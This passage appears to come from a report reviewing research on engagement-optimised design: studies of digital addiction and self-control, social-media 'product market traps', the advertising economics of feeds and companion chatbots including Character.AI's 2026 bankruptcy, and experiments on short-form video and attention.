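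The evidence for that explanation is weak. The researchers had usable records of 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only 6.8% of these were replies, so the finding probably rests on about 65 replies. They also didn't test whether replying caused the mismatch. Values also differ from wants, since a person who cares deeply about kindness may still want to read about a war. Even so, the difference between reposts and replies suggests that a company can learn more from some actions than from others. People usually deliberate more before following an account or reposting something than before sending an angry reply.

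### How much use people would rather avoid

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated how much people use social media against their own earlier wishes. They recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones in spring 2020 and installed an app that recorded their screen time. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

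The economists define addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which using something today makes people want to use it more tomorrow, and self-control problems, in which people use it more than they would have chosen in advance. They tested each part separately.

To test for habits, researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, compared with the control group. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that. The lasting reduction suggests that their earlier use had partly been a habit.

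To test for self-control problems, the researchers gave another randomly chosen group a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. A change to a limit took effect only the next day, and most people who reached a limit either had to wait before they could extend it or couldn't extend it at all. Nobody was paid to set limits, yet 78% of the group set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. The group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

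This is stronger evidence than a complaint in a survey. People who say they should spend less time on their phones may only be saying what sounds responsible. These participants acted on that view by restricting choices they expected to make later. An economist can treat those restrictions as a revealed preference too, but a company that records only what people do inside its app won't see them.

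The study's best-known figure is that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The economists combined the experiment with a mathematical model in which temptation affects people when they use the apps but not when they plan ahead. They then calculated how much less people would use the apps without that temptation. The result is more than twice the 22 minutes measured in the experiment because lower use today would also weaken tomorrow's habit. The measured figure is more reliable, since the 48 minutes depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds to its costs.

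People also differ widely from the average. In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), the economists estimated that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones. A feed tuned to average behaviour could suit many participants but serve others badly.

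The control group also underestimated its future use of the apps by about 6 minutes a day, even after a reminder of its recent use. This departs slightly from the perfect foresight in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

People can overuse social media and still be better off with it. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of self-control problems at about $20 billion a year across the United States. They also cite estimates that individual platforms are worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to their American users. In the cooking app example, this looks more like the version with some cliffhangers than the one that drives everyone away. Using social media less also had modest effects on well-being. People paid to cut down reported better concentration and less distraction, but no significant change in happiness, anxiety or depression.

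The experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos had spread across most platforms, and its participants were adult volunteers. The researchers guided people through choosing their limits, and they expect the tool alone would have had less effect. But adjusting the results to reflect the American population made the estimated self-control problem larger.

The 31% figure also doesn't measure how much engagement optimisation adds. People overeat chips that weren't designed to be irresistible, and they would probably spend some unwanted time on an unoptimised feed. To measure the company's contribution, researchers would need to compare features. Allcott and colleagues propose separating features that people would choose in advance, because they make the app more enjoyable, from features that people use but would rather do without. Both kinds can increase time spent.

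### Can people say what they want?

If behaviour can mislead, companies could instead ask users what they want. Economists have traditionally been wary of relying on what people say, because their answers may not predict what they do, or may reflect what they think the researcher wants to hear. Companies also have far fewer survey answers than clicks.

Milli and colleagues found another drawback when they simulated a feed of the tweets each person had said they wanted. It contained less anger and less partisan material than Twitter's ranking, but almost entirely because it removed tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. Even if people got what they asked for, a society might not want a feed that gives everyone only the hostility they agree with. The simulation chose from only about twenty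 tweets per person, and a larger pool might have included more civil posts from opponents.

People can also misjudge their own use. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed 380 American Instagram users, according to Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025). Of these, 18% agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted, but only 2% had symptoms indicating a risk of addiction. The researchers argue that most heavy use is a habit, and that news coverage encourages people to call it an addiction. They found that 4,383 American news articles mentioned "social media addiction" over three years, while only 50 mentioned "social media habit".

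In a second study, of 824 users, Anderson and Wood prompted some to think of their Instagram use as an addiction before answering questions about it. Those users felt less in control and blamed both themselves and the platform more. They also expressed a stronger desire to cut down, according to Nautilus' *You May Not Need to Slow Your Scroll*. If a short prompt can change how much people say they want to use an app, a company can't treat their answers as a stable measure of what they want either.

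This finding is somewhat relevant to *Digital Addiction*, whose participants answered questions about addictive behaviour before they received the time-limit tool. The questions may have encouraged them to set limits, but they can't explain the difference between the groups, because the control group answered the same questions.

The 2% figure has its own weaknesses. Users in the first study were 44 on average, and Natalia Martín-María, a psychologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its "addictive" nature* (2025), recommended repeating the work with people aged 12 to 30. She also noted that people with substance addictions may take a long time to realise they have a problem, if they ever do. Another specialist, Esther Rincón, pointed out that the main diagnostic manuals contain no diagnosis of social media addiction, so researchers have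 to rely on questionnaires to decide who is addicted.

The share of people who count as addicted depends heavily on the threshold. Anderson and Wood were looking for people at risk of a clinical condition. They used a questionnaire covering six symptoms, including failed attempts to cut down, according to Net Influencer's *Most Instagram Users Overestimate Their Addiction to Social Media*. Allcott and colleagues adapted some of their questions from a related scale for Facebook, and found that 41% of their participants often or always experienced at least one of the more severe signs of addiction. That figure covers smartphone use as a whole.

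The two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because a person can spend 48 minutes a day more than planned on social media without craving it or suffering withdrawal. Anderson and Wood's results are a good reason to avoid the word "addiction" for most users, but they don't show that those users are content with how much time they spend.

Companies can learn what people want from the time limits they set, without relying entirely on surveys or on what people do once they are scrolling. But the usual tools are a poor test. Most platforms and phones already offer limits, and few people use them, partly because they are buried in settings menus. Most built-in versions also let people override a limit immediately. Low uptake therefore doesn't prove that users are satisfied.

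## Do revenue and competition push companies towards engagement?

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a company harms its users by mistake because it can't tell satisfied users from those who can't stop. A company that sells advertising has less reason to correct this mistake, since users who can't stop still see the ads. How far it can pursue engagement at users' expense depends on whether they have better alternatives and how much an extra minute of use costs to supply.

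### How advertising turns time into money

A platform's advertising revenue is roughly:

revenue = users × minutes per user × ads per minute × price per ad

Suppose a video app has 10 million daily users, who each watch for 30 minutes a day. It shows one ad every two minutes, and advertisers pay half a cent for each. The app shows 150 million ads a day and earns $750,000. If a design change adds three minutes to the average user's day, daily revenue rises to $825,000. Over a year, that adds about $27 million without any new users. In practice the gain might be smaller, because advertisers may pay less to reach someone who has already seen fifteen ads without buying anything.

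The app could also show ads more often, but people would then watch less. Suppose that showing one ad a minute cuts viewing to 20 minutes. Each person then sees 20 ads instead of 15, and revenue rises to $1 million. If showing three ads every two minutes cut viewing to 10 minutes, each person would see 15 ads again and the extra revenue would disappear.

Good videos ease this trade-off, since people will sit through more ads to watch them. Chen, Li and Preuss (2025), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, model this idea mathematically. Viewers watch only if the feed as a whole is worth their time, and creators make good videos only if enough people see them. The platform would like to direct all attention to ads, but it has to give some to creators, or there would be nothing to keep viewers watching.

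An advertising-funded platform therefore has an interest in quality, though viewers may not get much of the benefit. When the videos improve, the platform can add ads until the feed is once again only just worth watching. Chen and colleagues find that viewers spend more time on such a platform than they would on one designed to benefit its users. The ad-funded platform also shows popular creators' videos to people who have no interest in the subject, because a larger audience encourages those creators to work harder. If ads are lucrative enough, the platform doesn't need to do this because it can pay creators instead.

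In *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026), a general rise in advertising profits discourages a platform from investing in content quality, because the platform serves more people to show them ads and then has to let users keep more of the benefit of any improvement.

### Rivalry for a limited amount of attention

Economists usually expect competition to protect customers, who can leave a bad product for a better one. Harris, who describes a "race to the bottom of the brain stem", assumes that competition harms them. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) shows that competition can do either, depending mainly on how much attention users have left to give.

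In their model, each platform chooses how addictive to make its service. A more addictive service is less worth joining, but once people have joined, they gain more from each extra minute. Cliffhangers in a cooking series might work this way if they make the series more irritating overall but the next episode harder to skip. Users see how addictive each service is, decide which ones to join, and then divide their time among them. The services are free, and each platform earns more the longer people stay.

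Suppose someone has one free hour in the evening. If there is only one app, it gets the whole hour anyway and gains nothing by becoming more addictive. If there are two similar apps, they split the hour evenly, and each can take minutes from the other by adding cliffhangers. If both add them, each still gets half an hour, but the user has a worse evening.

But when a user's whole evening is free, a company with the only app can gain time by making it more addictive, and it will continue until the user is almost ready to give the app up. A rival restrains the company, because the user could drop the more irritating app and still have the other.

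One of Ichihashi and Kim's own examples shows the reversal in numbers. The benefit a user gets from an app is 1 − e^−(a − d), where a is the attention spent on it and d is its addictiveness. Each unit of attention also costs the user 0.5, for the other things they could have done. Solving the example for two amounts of available attention gives:

| Attention available | Number of apps | Addictiveness of each | User's net benefit |
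|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | One | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | Two | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | One | 0.31 | 0 |
| 1.0 | Two | 0.16 | 0.07 |

A user who has little attention to spare is better off with one app, even though two apps offer more variety. If the user has more attention available, competition halves addictiveness and leaves the user with some benefit.

The first result depends on a delicate assumption. When attention is scarce, a single app earns the same whether or not it is mildly addictive, and Ichihashi and Kim assume that it then chooses what is best for the user. If it chose the worst instead, competition would always help. They can drop this assumption if addictive features cost money to develop, because a single app then has a reason not to develop them. If the features are expensive enough, competition makes services more addictive however much attention users have. This also hurts the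 platforms, which would all earn more if they could agree to limit addictiveness.

The model has one typical user, who foresees the effects of joining. It leaves out the pull of friends who have already joined, and it contains no data. Ichihashi and Kim name infinite scroll and intrusive notifications as examples of addictive features, but leave the question of which real features behave as the model assumes to later research. Harris's race is therefore possible in theory, and most plausible where people's leisure time is already full.

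### When competition rewards a less absorbing product

In the model, the race would stop if people could use only one platform. They would pick the least addictive one, so rivals would have to offer a service with no addictive features. Competition also works normally when a feature both pleases people and holds their attention, because users then have no reason to avoid it.

A third condition is a flat price. In the model, a platform that earns the same fee however long people stay has no reason to make its service worse to keep them longer, so it makes the service as good as possible. Ichihashi and Kim give Netflix and YouTube Premium as examples. But Netflix plays the next episode automatically, and the experiment described earlier found that this lengthens viewing. One likely reason is that real subscribers decide every month whether to renew, while the users in the model pay once. A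 company that believes heavy viewers are less likely to cancel has a reason to encourage more viewing.

Charging a flat price doesn't always leave users better off. Ichihashi and Kim find that when total attention is fixed and there are at least two platforms, people do better with free, somewhat addictive services than with excellent ones that charge. Each free platform has to compete with the strong pull of its rivals, whereas a platform that charges can take more of the benefit through its price.

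Competition can also affect the number of ads. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) considers a rival to Instagram that switches to extremely addictive videos, which lengthen each visit but make people less willing to come back. Although this makes the rival worse at attracting people, Instagram may respond by showing fewer ads, and may even be used more than before. In *Platform Competition with User-Generated Content* (2025), a platform that shows too many ads drives away the contributors who care most about quality, which makes the content worse for everyone else.

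All these restraints rely on users being willing to leave.

### When everyone else is on the app

People find it harder to leave a social media platform when their friends stay on it. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that tested whether people use social media partly because others do. The paper defines a product market trap as a product that people feel pressured to use because others use it, even though they would prefer it did not exist. A platform like this can keep users who would be better off if nobody had it.

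In the experiment, researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to switch off a TikTok or Instagram account for four weeks. The researchers said they would later draw an amount at random and offer it only to students whose answers suggested they would accept. This gave students a reason to answer truthfully, since anyone who exaggerated might miss an offer they would have liked.

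The researchers asked students the question under three scenarios. In the first, everyone else would keep using the app. In the second, the other participants at the student's university would also be asked to switch off, and some presumably would. In the third, all participants at the university, including the student, would switch off together, and students could say that they would pay for this to happen.

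| Situation, for four weeks | TikTok users, on average | Instagram users, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Switching off when others are asked to as well | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| Everyone switching off together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The same people who wanted $55 to give up TikTok on their own would, on average, have paid $24 to see it disappear from their campus. Students who didn't use the apps were even keener, with 83% willing to pay something to have TikTok switched off and 56% to have Instagram switched off. This suggests that the apps make people who stay away worse off, perhaps because they miss invitations and jokes that everyone else has seen.

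Fear of missing out was the most common reason people gave for still using an app they wanted switched off. It was the main reason for 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users. Only 5% of students said they would prefer a world without a maps app, which has no social side and was included as a comparison.

In the payment questions, the result is much stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. Only 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the app's existence, and the average was negative because they felt more strongly than the rest. But when asked directly, 57% of Instagram users and 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the app. A four-week break by the whole campus may also appeal to people who would not want the app gone for good. Bursztyn and colleagues also point out that students are not typical of all users.

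Even so, the experiment undermines the common practice of valuing free apps by asking how much one person would need to be paid to quit while everyone else stays. By that measure, TikTok looks valuable to about 90% of its users. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the outside option (life without the app) gets worse as more people join, so a company can make its product more irritating than users would otherwise tolerate.

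The experiment did not change how the apps rank posts, so it can't show how much of the trap comes from engagement optimisation. A chronological feed without ads could also trap people if all their friends were on it. But once people are trapped, a new competitor with a calmer product has to persuade whole groups of friends to move at once.

This trap should be weaker for chatbots. A student who gives up a companion chatbot doesn't miss messages from classmates, and nobody else's chatbot gets worse. Users may still find it hard to leave for other reasons, such as the history they have built with a character.

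### Long conversations and flat subscriptions

Under a flat subscription, each chatbot reply reduces the company's profit. Suppose a companion chatbot costs $10 a month and each message costs the company a fifth of a cent in computing. The hypothetical customers below differ in how much they talk and how long they keep paying.

| Customer | Messages a month | Monthly profit | Months subscribed | Total profit |
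|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 500 | $9 | 3 | $27 |
| Attached | 2,000 | $6 | 8 | $48 |
| Constantly talking | 6,000 | −$2 | 12 | −$24 |

A company selling chatbot subscriptions makes the most each month from casual customers, as a gym does from members who rarely come, but it makes the most over the whole subscription from customers who are attached to the chatbot and keep paying. Subscriptions therefore weaken the incentive to maximise time spent, while leaving a strong incentive to keep customers subscribed. This matters for the criticism about intimacy because someone can be deeply attached to a companion they talk to for twenty minutes a day.

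Collecting personal data can also help a service keep its users. Ichihashi and Kim apply their model to a service that collects a lot of personal information, which makes it less attractive to join but lets it offer more to people who stay. A chatbot that remembers a user's divorce, job and sleeping habits may fit this description. The user has given up privacy by sharing these details, and would have to start again with a competitor.

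Advertising pushes companies to increase use of their products. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on its free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription. The test began in February. OpenAI's rules allowed a labelled ad below an answer when a sponsored product was relevant to the conversation. The company said that ads would not influence the answers, that advertisers would not see people's conversations, and that no ads would appear near sensitive subjects such as mental health. It also repeated that it did not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

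Ads chosen for their relevance to a conversation work more like search ads than like ads in a video feed. Someone who spends two minutes comparing tents may be worth more to an advertiser than someone who spends two hours describing a bad week, and OpenAI's rules could keep ads out of parts of the longer conversation. The incentive to prolong emotional conversations is therefore indirect. People who confide in ChatGPT may get into the habit of using it, and later ask it about things they want to buy.

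In February 2026 Anthropic said it would keep Claude free of ads. It argued that even ads kept separate from Claude's answers would give the company a reason to optimise for how long people talk and how often they return, when the most useful conversation might be short. It also noted that people discuss sensitive matters with Claude, and that advertising tends to expand once introduced. Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and business customers, so this commitment cost it less than it would have cost OpenAI, which has far more non-paying users. A subscription business also benefits from return visits, so refusing ads removes only part of the incentive Anthropic describes.

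### Character.AI: heavy use and heavy losses

Character Technologies, the owner of Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, even though its service had the kind of engagement that critics assume is profitable. Character.AI lets people chat with AI versions of their favourite characters. Chapter 11 is a US procedure that lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. In a court application quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company said it had "amassed a large and engaged user base" but couldn't generate enough cash.

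The chief executive, Colin Adams, gave the figures in a sworn declaration the next day. According to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, it put the number of monthly users at about 12 million and their average use at about 120 minutes a day. The company had introduced advertising in mid-2025, and by August 2026 ads brought in nearly half its revenue. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) gives its computing costs for January to August as $56.1 million, and Bot Mutiny, drawing on 404 Media's reporting, puts pay and benefits for the same months at $19.7 million. Converted to monthly amounts, the accounts look like this:

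| Item | Amount per month |
|---|---|
| Subscription revenue, August 2026 | $2.8 million |
| Advertising revenue, August 2026 | $2.5 million |
| Computing, average for January to August | $7.0 million |
| Pay and benefits, average for January to August | $2.5 million |
| Operating loss, August 2026 | $8–9 million |

If all 12 million people had used the app for two hours every day in August, they would have spent 744 million hours on it. Each hour would have earned about a third of a cent from advertising and cost nearly a cent in computing. Many monthly users probably don't open the app every day, but fewer hours would raise both figures in the same proportion.

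An extra hour of conversation may have cost less than the average hour, because part of the computing bill pays for developing models, which costs the same however much people talk. If advertising revenue rises in proportion to use, longer conversations lose money when more than about 36% of the computing bill also rises with use. The share seems likely to be higher than that for a service that mainly generates replies, but the reported figures don't separate the costs that rise with use from those that don't.

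The company responded by making conversations cheaper to run. It moved to less expensive chips and adapted freely available models instead of developing its own, according to Bot Mutiny. 404 Media's *Lobotomized Character AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* reported that the company had also put many ads in the app and replaced several models that users liked. One user called the new model "lobotomized". Financial pressure had apparently made the chatbot less absorbing for at least some users.

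Character.AI is an imperfect test of the economics, because it also faced lawsuits and pressure from regulators. In October 2025 it began restricting open-ended chats for users under 18, and it eventually ended them. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". But *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company's filings described the business as unsustainable even without its legal problems. Computing and staff pay alone came to about $9.5 million a month, over $4 million more than the company earned in its best month.

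Character.AI could still have had a reason to pursue engagement despite these losses. Investors put in $150 million in 2023 and valued the company at $1 billion, though its subscriptions were still bringing in only about $0.6 million a month in January 2024. They were presumably paying for the profits that a large and devoted audience might bring later. As long as investors think that way, a company can benefit from raising engagement even if every conversation loses money.

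Larger companies can keep this up for longer. Koebler argues, in Bot Mutiny's summary, that OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly raised money, while Google and Meta can fund their chatbots with advertising revenue from their other products. People are also spending more on companions. PYMNTS reports that companion apps earned $150 million on mobile in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as in the same quarter of 2023.

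Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won an auction for the Character.AI app, brand and models in early December, with a bid of over $32 million. Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), adult users' chat histories will move with the app, while the accounts and data of users under 18 will not. A court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

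The economics may be better for the new owner. Character.AI's computing bill had fallen from $13.8 million a month in 2024 to about half that in 2026, while its monthly advertising revenue had grown fivefold in 13 months. If computing keeps getting cheaper and advertisers keep paying, an extra hour of conversation will eventually earn more than it costs, and the owner will have the same reason as a social media company to prolong conversations.

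## Does engagement-driven design fragment attention?

Companies can get people to use a product for longer without breaking up their attention. A good film, for example, holds an audience's attention for two hours. Whether social media fragments attention depends partly on what "fragmented" means, since the word can refer to at least four different changes.

| What changes | Example | How researchers measure it |
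|---|---|---|
| Task switching | A worker leaves a report to check messages and comes back ten minutes later | Logs of how long people stay on one screen |
| Sustained attention | A driver's mind wanders on a long, empty road | Accuracy on a simple, monotonous task |
| Memory for intentions | Someone picks up a phone to check a train time, watches videos and forgets the train | Tests in which people have to remember a planned action while doing something else |
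| Turnover of public topics | A scandal that would once have filled the news for a week is gone in two days | How long hashtags, films or searches stay popular |

One can change without the others. Someone who switches tasks all day may still concentrate well with the phone in another room. Public topics could also come and go faster because there are more of them, even if nobody's concentration had changed.

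### How a product can hold people and still distract them

A feed can keep someone on an app for forty minutes without holding their attention on any one thing for more than thirty seconds. Short videos typically last 20 to 40 seconds, and YouTube Shorts alone gets over 200 billion views a day, according to *Seeing Your Mindless Face* (2026). At 30 seconds each, a forty-minute session contains 80 videos, most on a new subject.

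Short items suit a company that optimises for engagement. A dull item does little harm to engagement because the next is seconds away. Each item also provides another reaction for training the ranking model, so 80 clips provide far more information than one documentary.

The company also gains from return visits, which notifications encourage, even when they interrupt the user's work or dinner. *Phone in the Room, Mind on the Roam* describes an experiment in which interruptions of just 2.8 seconds led people to make more errors in a task with a fixed sequence of steps.

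Optimising for engagement can also reduce switching. After YouTube moved from clicks to watch time in 2012, people spent longer on each video. The effect on attention depends on which measure a company optimises for and what kind of material it shows.

### How long people stay on one screen

The best-known figures on task switching come from Gloria Mark, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine. In 2004 her team followed office workers with stopwatches and found that they spent about two and a half minutes on a screen before switching. By 2012, the average was 75 seconds, measured with software logs. In her 2023 book *Attention Span*, Mark gives an average of about 47 seconds for more recent studies.

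These studies recorded what people did, so they are better evidence than people's impressions of their own habits. But they can't show why the average fell. They covered small groups of workers in different jobs, and the method changed from stopwatches to software. Office work changed too. Someone writing a report may move between a document, a spreadsheet and a web page dozens of times without leaving the task.

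The logs also come mainly from work computers, where email and office chat account for many of the switches, so they provide little evidence about feeds on phones. Mark found that people interrupt themselves nearly as often as other people or devices interrupt them. They may have picked up this habit from years of notifications, but ordinary boredom could also explain it.

### Two weeks without mobile internet

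In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) report the strongest experiment on sustained attention. They recruited 467 iPhone users in the United States and Canada who agreed to install an app that blocked all mobile internet for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and go online on a computer. A randomly chosen group started immediately, while the rest served as a control group for two weeks before starting their own block.

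All participants were asked to take a five-minute attention test at the start, after two weeks and after four. They watched pictures of cities and mountains on a screen and pressed the space bar for cities, which made up 90% of the pictures, but not for mountains. The task is easy but monotonous, so mistakes are a reasonable sign that someone's concentration has lapsed.

The first group's average accuracy score rose from 2.75 to 2.91 during the block, while the control group's barely changed, from 2.85 to 2.81. When the control group then blocked the internet, its score rose to 3.00. Across both groups, the improvement was 0.23 standard deviations. That is small by the usual standards of psychology, but the researchers estimate it is about as large as the decline from ten years of ageing.

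Many people didn't benefit. In the first two weeks, 59% of those who blocked the internet improved on the test, compared with 46% of those who didn't block it, and a gap that size could be due to chance (p = 0.062).

Most participants also failed to follow the instructions. Of the 467, 266 set up the block and only 119 kept it on for at least ten of the 14 days. The researchers rightly kept the others in their main analysis to preserve the random comparison. Even so, average phone use in the first group fell by about half, from 314 minutes a day to 161. Those who complied had only a slightly larger gain in attention, at 0.26 standard deviations.

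The results may not apply to everyone. The attention analysis used 244 people who completed all three tests, and people who stayed in the study had better concentration to begin with. Most participants (83%) described themselves as motivated to use their phones less. Participants also knew the study was about smartphones and well-being, and may have tried harder on the test after two weeks of effort.

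In the first group, self-reported lapses of attention improved by 0.79 standard deviations, over three times as much as the test score. Expectations could have affected people's self-reports more than their test scores. The questions also covered everyday absent-mindedness, which the test may not capture, but the gap is still a good reason to be careful with studies that only ask people how well they concentrate.

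The experiment is good evidence that constant internet access slightly weakens sustained attention in people who want to use their phones less. It can't show that engagement-driven design is responsible, because the app blocked maps, banking and work email along with TikTok. Adrian Ward, one of the researchers, suggested in Texas McCombs' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone* that companies could charge for subscriptions so they wouldn't have to bombard users with flashy ads. The experiment didn't test whether that would help.

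Castelo and colleagues also did not find out how the block improved attention. Participants slept slightly more, felt more in control of themselves and spent more time offline. These changes helped explain their better mood, but not their better test scores. The researchers suggest that people may have had more practice at focusing on one thing.

The *Digital Addiction* experiment, which paid people to cut down, came closer to testing social media itself, but it measured concentration by self-report rather than with an attention test.

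Some psychologists have made a stronger claim, that a phone weakens concentration even when nobody touches it. Early experiments found that people had less working memory (the capacity to hold and use information for a few seconds) when their phone was nearby. *Phone in the Room, Mind on the Roam* notes that some later studies confirmed the effect, others found nothing or gave inconsistent results, and one found that a phone's presence could have benefits in some contexts. Castelo and colleagues cite meta-analyses, which combine many studies, that found a small but nonzero average effect. Even if the effect is real, it may have little to do with feeds. For example, a parent might glance at a silent phone because their child's school could call.

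### Forgetting what you meant to do

In *Short-Form Videos Degrade Our Capacity to Retain Intentions*, Chiossi, Haliburton and colleagues (2023) tested whether a break on social media worsens prospective memory, the ability to remember to do what one intended. Sixty people judged whether strings of letters on a computer screen were real German words. They also had to remember to press a special key whenever the German word for blue, purple or green appeared. Halfway through, they took a ten-minute break in four groups of 15, which rested, scrolled through Twitter, watched a single YouTube video or watched TikTok.

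In the TikTok group, accuracy on the colour words fell from 80% to 49%, while the other groups showed no significant decline. The TikTok group still recognised ordinary words as well as before, so its members hadn't simply become tired or careless.

This is a very large effect for ten minutes of video, and it may well be an overestimate. Each group had only 15 people, and the colour words appeared only 16 times after the break. The researchers randomly chose who rested, but everyone else used the app on which they already spent the most time. The TikTok group therefore consisted of people who favoured TikTok, and they may have reacted differently to an interruption for other reasons. The groups gave similar answers to questionnaires about social media addiction and absent-minded phone use, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

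The Twitter result is the most interesting one for the argument about engagement. Participants scrolled through their own feeds on both apps, and Twitter's default feed also ranked posts by predicted reactions. If such ranking were enough to make people forget their plans, Twitter should have had some effect too. Chiossi and colleagues suspect the combination of video and rapid switching, though they acknowledge that something else could explain the result.

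Barton and Smyth (2025), in *Context-switching in short-form videos*, tested the switching directly with 45 people. One group could switch between short videos without limit, another only a limited amount, and a third watched no short videos. Unlimited switching worsened memory for intentions, which supports Chiossi and colleagues' suspicion. But limited switching improved this kind of memory. It isn't obvious why watching a few short videos should do that, so the result needs repeating with more people.

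If rapid switching is the cause of fragmented attention, engagement optimisation may be only indirectly to blame. A television remote control also lets people switch rapidly, and it has no ranking model, though ranking might give people a reason to keep switching.

Short clips may also be harder to remember when viewers don't control the switching. PsyPost describes an experiment in which 180 students watched ten minutes of travel video, either as a continuous documentary or cut into short clips. Both versions contained the same information, but the students who saw the clips scored lower on a surprise quiz immediately afterwards. The experiment isolates the effect of cutting up the material. However, it measured memory, and the students may not have been trying to remember the videos.

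Other experiments have tested how well people concentrate after watching short videos. *Swiping Disrupts Switching* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared 72 people who watched short videos for 30 minutes, watched a documentary or watched nothing. Those who saw the short videos seemed to make less use of cues that helped them prepare for the next task. The researchers call this evidence preliminary. San Diego State University's website (SDSU, 2025) reports a study that linked scrolling on TikTok to poorer focus on a reading task afterwards. One of the researchers suggested that the change from passive watching to active reading may be too great, in which case the poorer focus would be a temporary effect of switching activities.

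Sutrisno's (2025) master's thesis, *Attention in the Age of Tiktok*, found no effect on attention. It compared TikTok users who spent ten minutes on their own feeds with others who spent ten minutes on a jigsaw puzzle, 110 people in total. The two groups did equally well on a test of alertness, directing attention to the right place and ignoring conflicting information. Recent time on TikTok didn't predict scores either. The result deserves at least as much weight as Chiossi and colleagues' because the thesis had nearly twice as many participants. Both results could be right, though, since someone can forget a plan while remaining alert.

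Together, these experiments make it plausible that rapid switching between videos briefly disrupts memory for intentions. They are too small and inconsistent to support the unqualified claim in *Seeing Your Mindless Face* that it "significantly degrades prospective memory". They also can't show lasting harm, because they tested people within minutes or, at most, about a day. A newer experiment on short-form video and rapid switching, listed on the CHI 2026 map, has the same limitation because it measured only the immediate effects of a ten-minute exposure.

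### Do short videos weaken attention, or attract people who struggle with it?

Surveys can capture years of use, and they cover far more people. *Feeds, feelings, and focus* (Nguyen, Walters and colleagues, 2025) combined 71 studies of short-form video with 98,299 participants. People who used it more tended to have poorer attention (a correlation of −0.38) and poorer inhibitory control, the ability to stop oneself acting on an impulse (−0.41). Researchers usually describe correlations of this size as moderate.

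The organisational psychologist Adam Grant and others shared the findings on social media, citing the full number of studies or participants. But Brown (2025) pointed out in *Study: Short-Form Video Isn't Rotting Your Brain* that only 14 of the studies measured attention or other mental abilities, and that all 14 took place in China. According to Silicon Canals, most of those 14 relied on people's ratings of their own attention and self-control.

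The strength of the link also depended on how researchers measured use. Mental abilities had a correlation of −0.37 with scores on questionnaires about addictive viewing, but −0.20 with time spent watching, so viewing time accounts for about 4% of the differences in ability between people. Brown argues that if short videos damaged attention, the people who watched longest should be clearly worse off.

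That objection is fair but not decisive. People often misjudge how long they spend on their phones, and such errors make a real link look weaker than it is. But part of the stronger correlation may come from asking nearly the same question twice. Questionnaires about addictive viewing ask whether people struggle to stop watching, and questionnaires about inhibitory control ask whether they struggle to stop themselves in general.

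Even a perfectly measured correlation between short-video use and poor concentration wouldn't show which came first. People who find it hard to concentrate may prefer videos that require only thirty seconds of attention. Silicon Canals reports that Nguyen and colleagues raised a similar possibility, that people in distress may turn to short videos for relief. Only about one study in ten accounted for other social media use, so the correlations may partly reflect time online in general.

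According to the review by Nguyen and colleagues, *Understanding the Effects of Short-Form Videos on Sustained Attention* (Lin, Chung and colleagues, 2024) found that people who watched more short videos had poorer sustained attention. In a longer experiment, however, watching short videos made no significant difference.

Other surveys have found links with some parts of attention but not others. *Use it or Lose it* measured short-video use and sustained attention in 385 people, each both objectively and by self-report, and found a significant link in three of the four pairings. In a study reported by PsyPost, people who often liked and commented on short videos were less ready to respond to sudden signals. The pattern was weaker for passive watching. That study found no clear link with executive control, the part of attention that deals with conflicting demands. This is surprising if short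 videos weaken self-control.

Children might be more vulnerable, but much of the research on them has the same weakness. *Short-Form Video Media Use Is Associated With Greater Inattentive Symptoms*, a survey of school-age children in Thailand, measured viewing and inattention at a single point in time.

Following the same children for several years is more informative. In a study published in December 2025, Samson Nivins and colleagues did this with over 8,000 American children from about age 10 to 14. Children who spent more time on social media became slightly more inattentive over the following years, according to their parents. Watching television and playing video games were not linked to such an increase. Children who were already inattentive didn't go on to use social media more.

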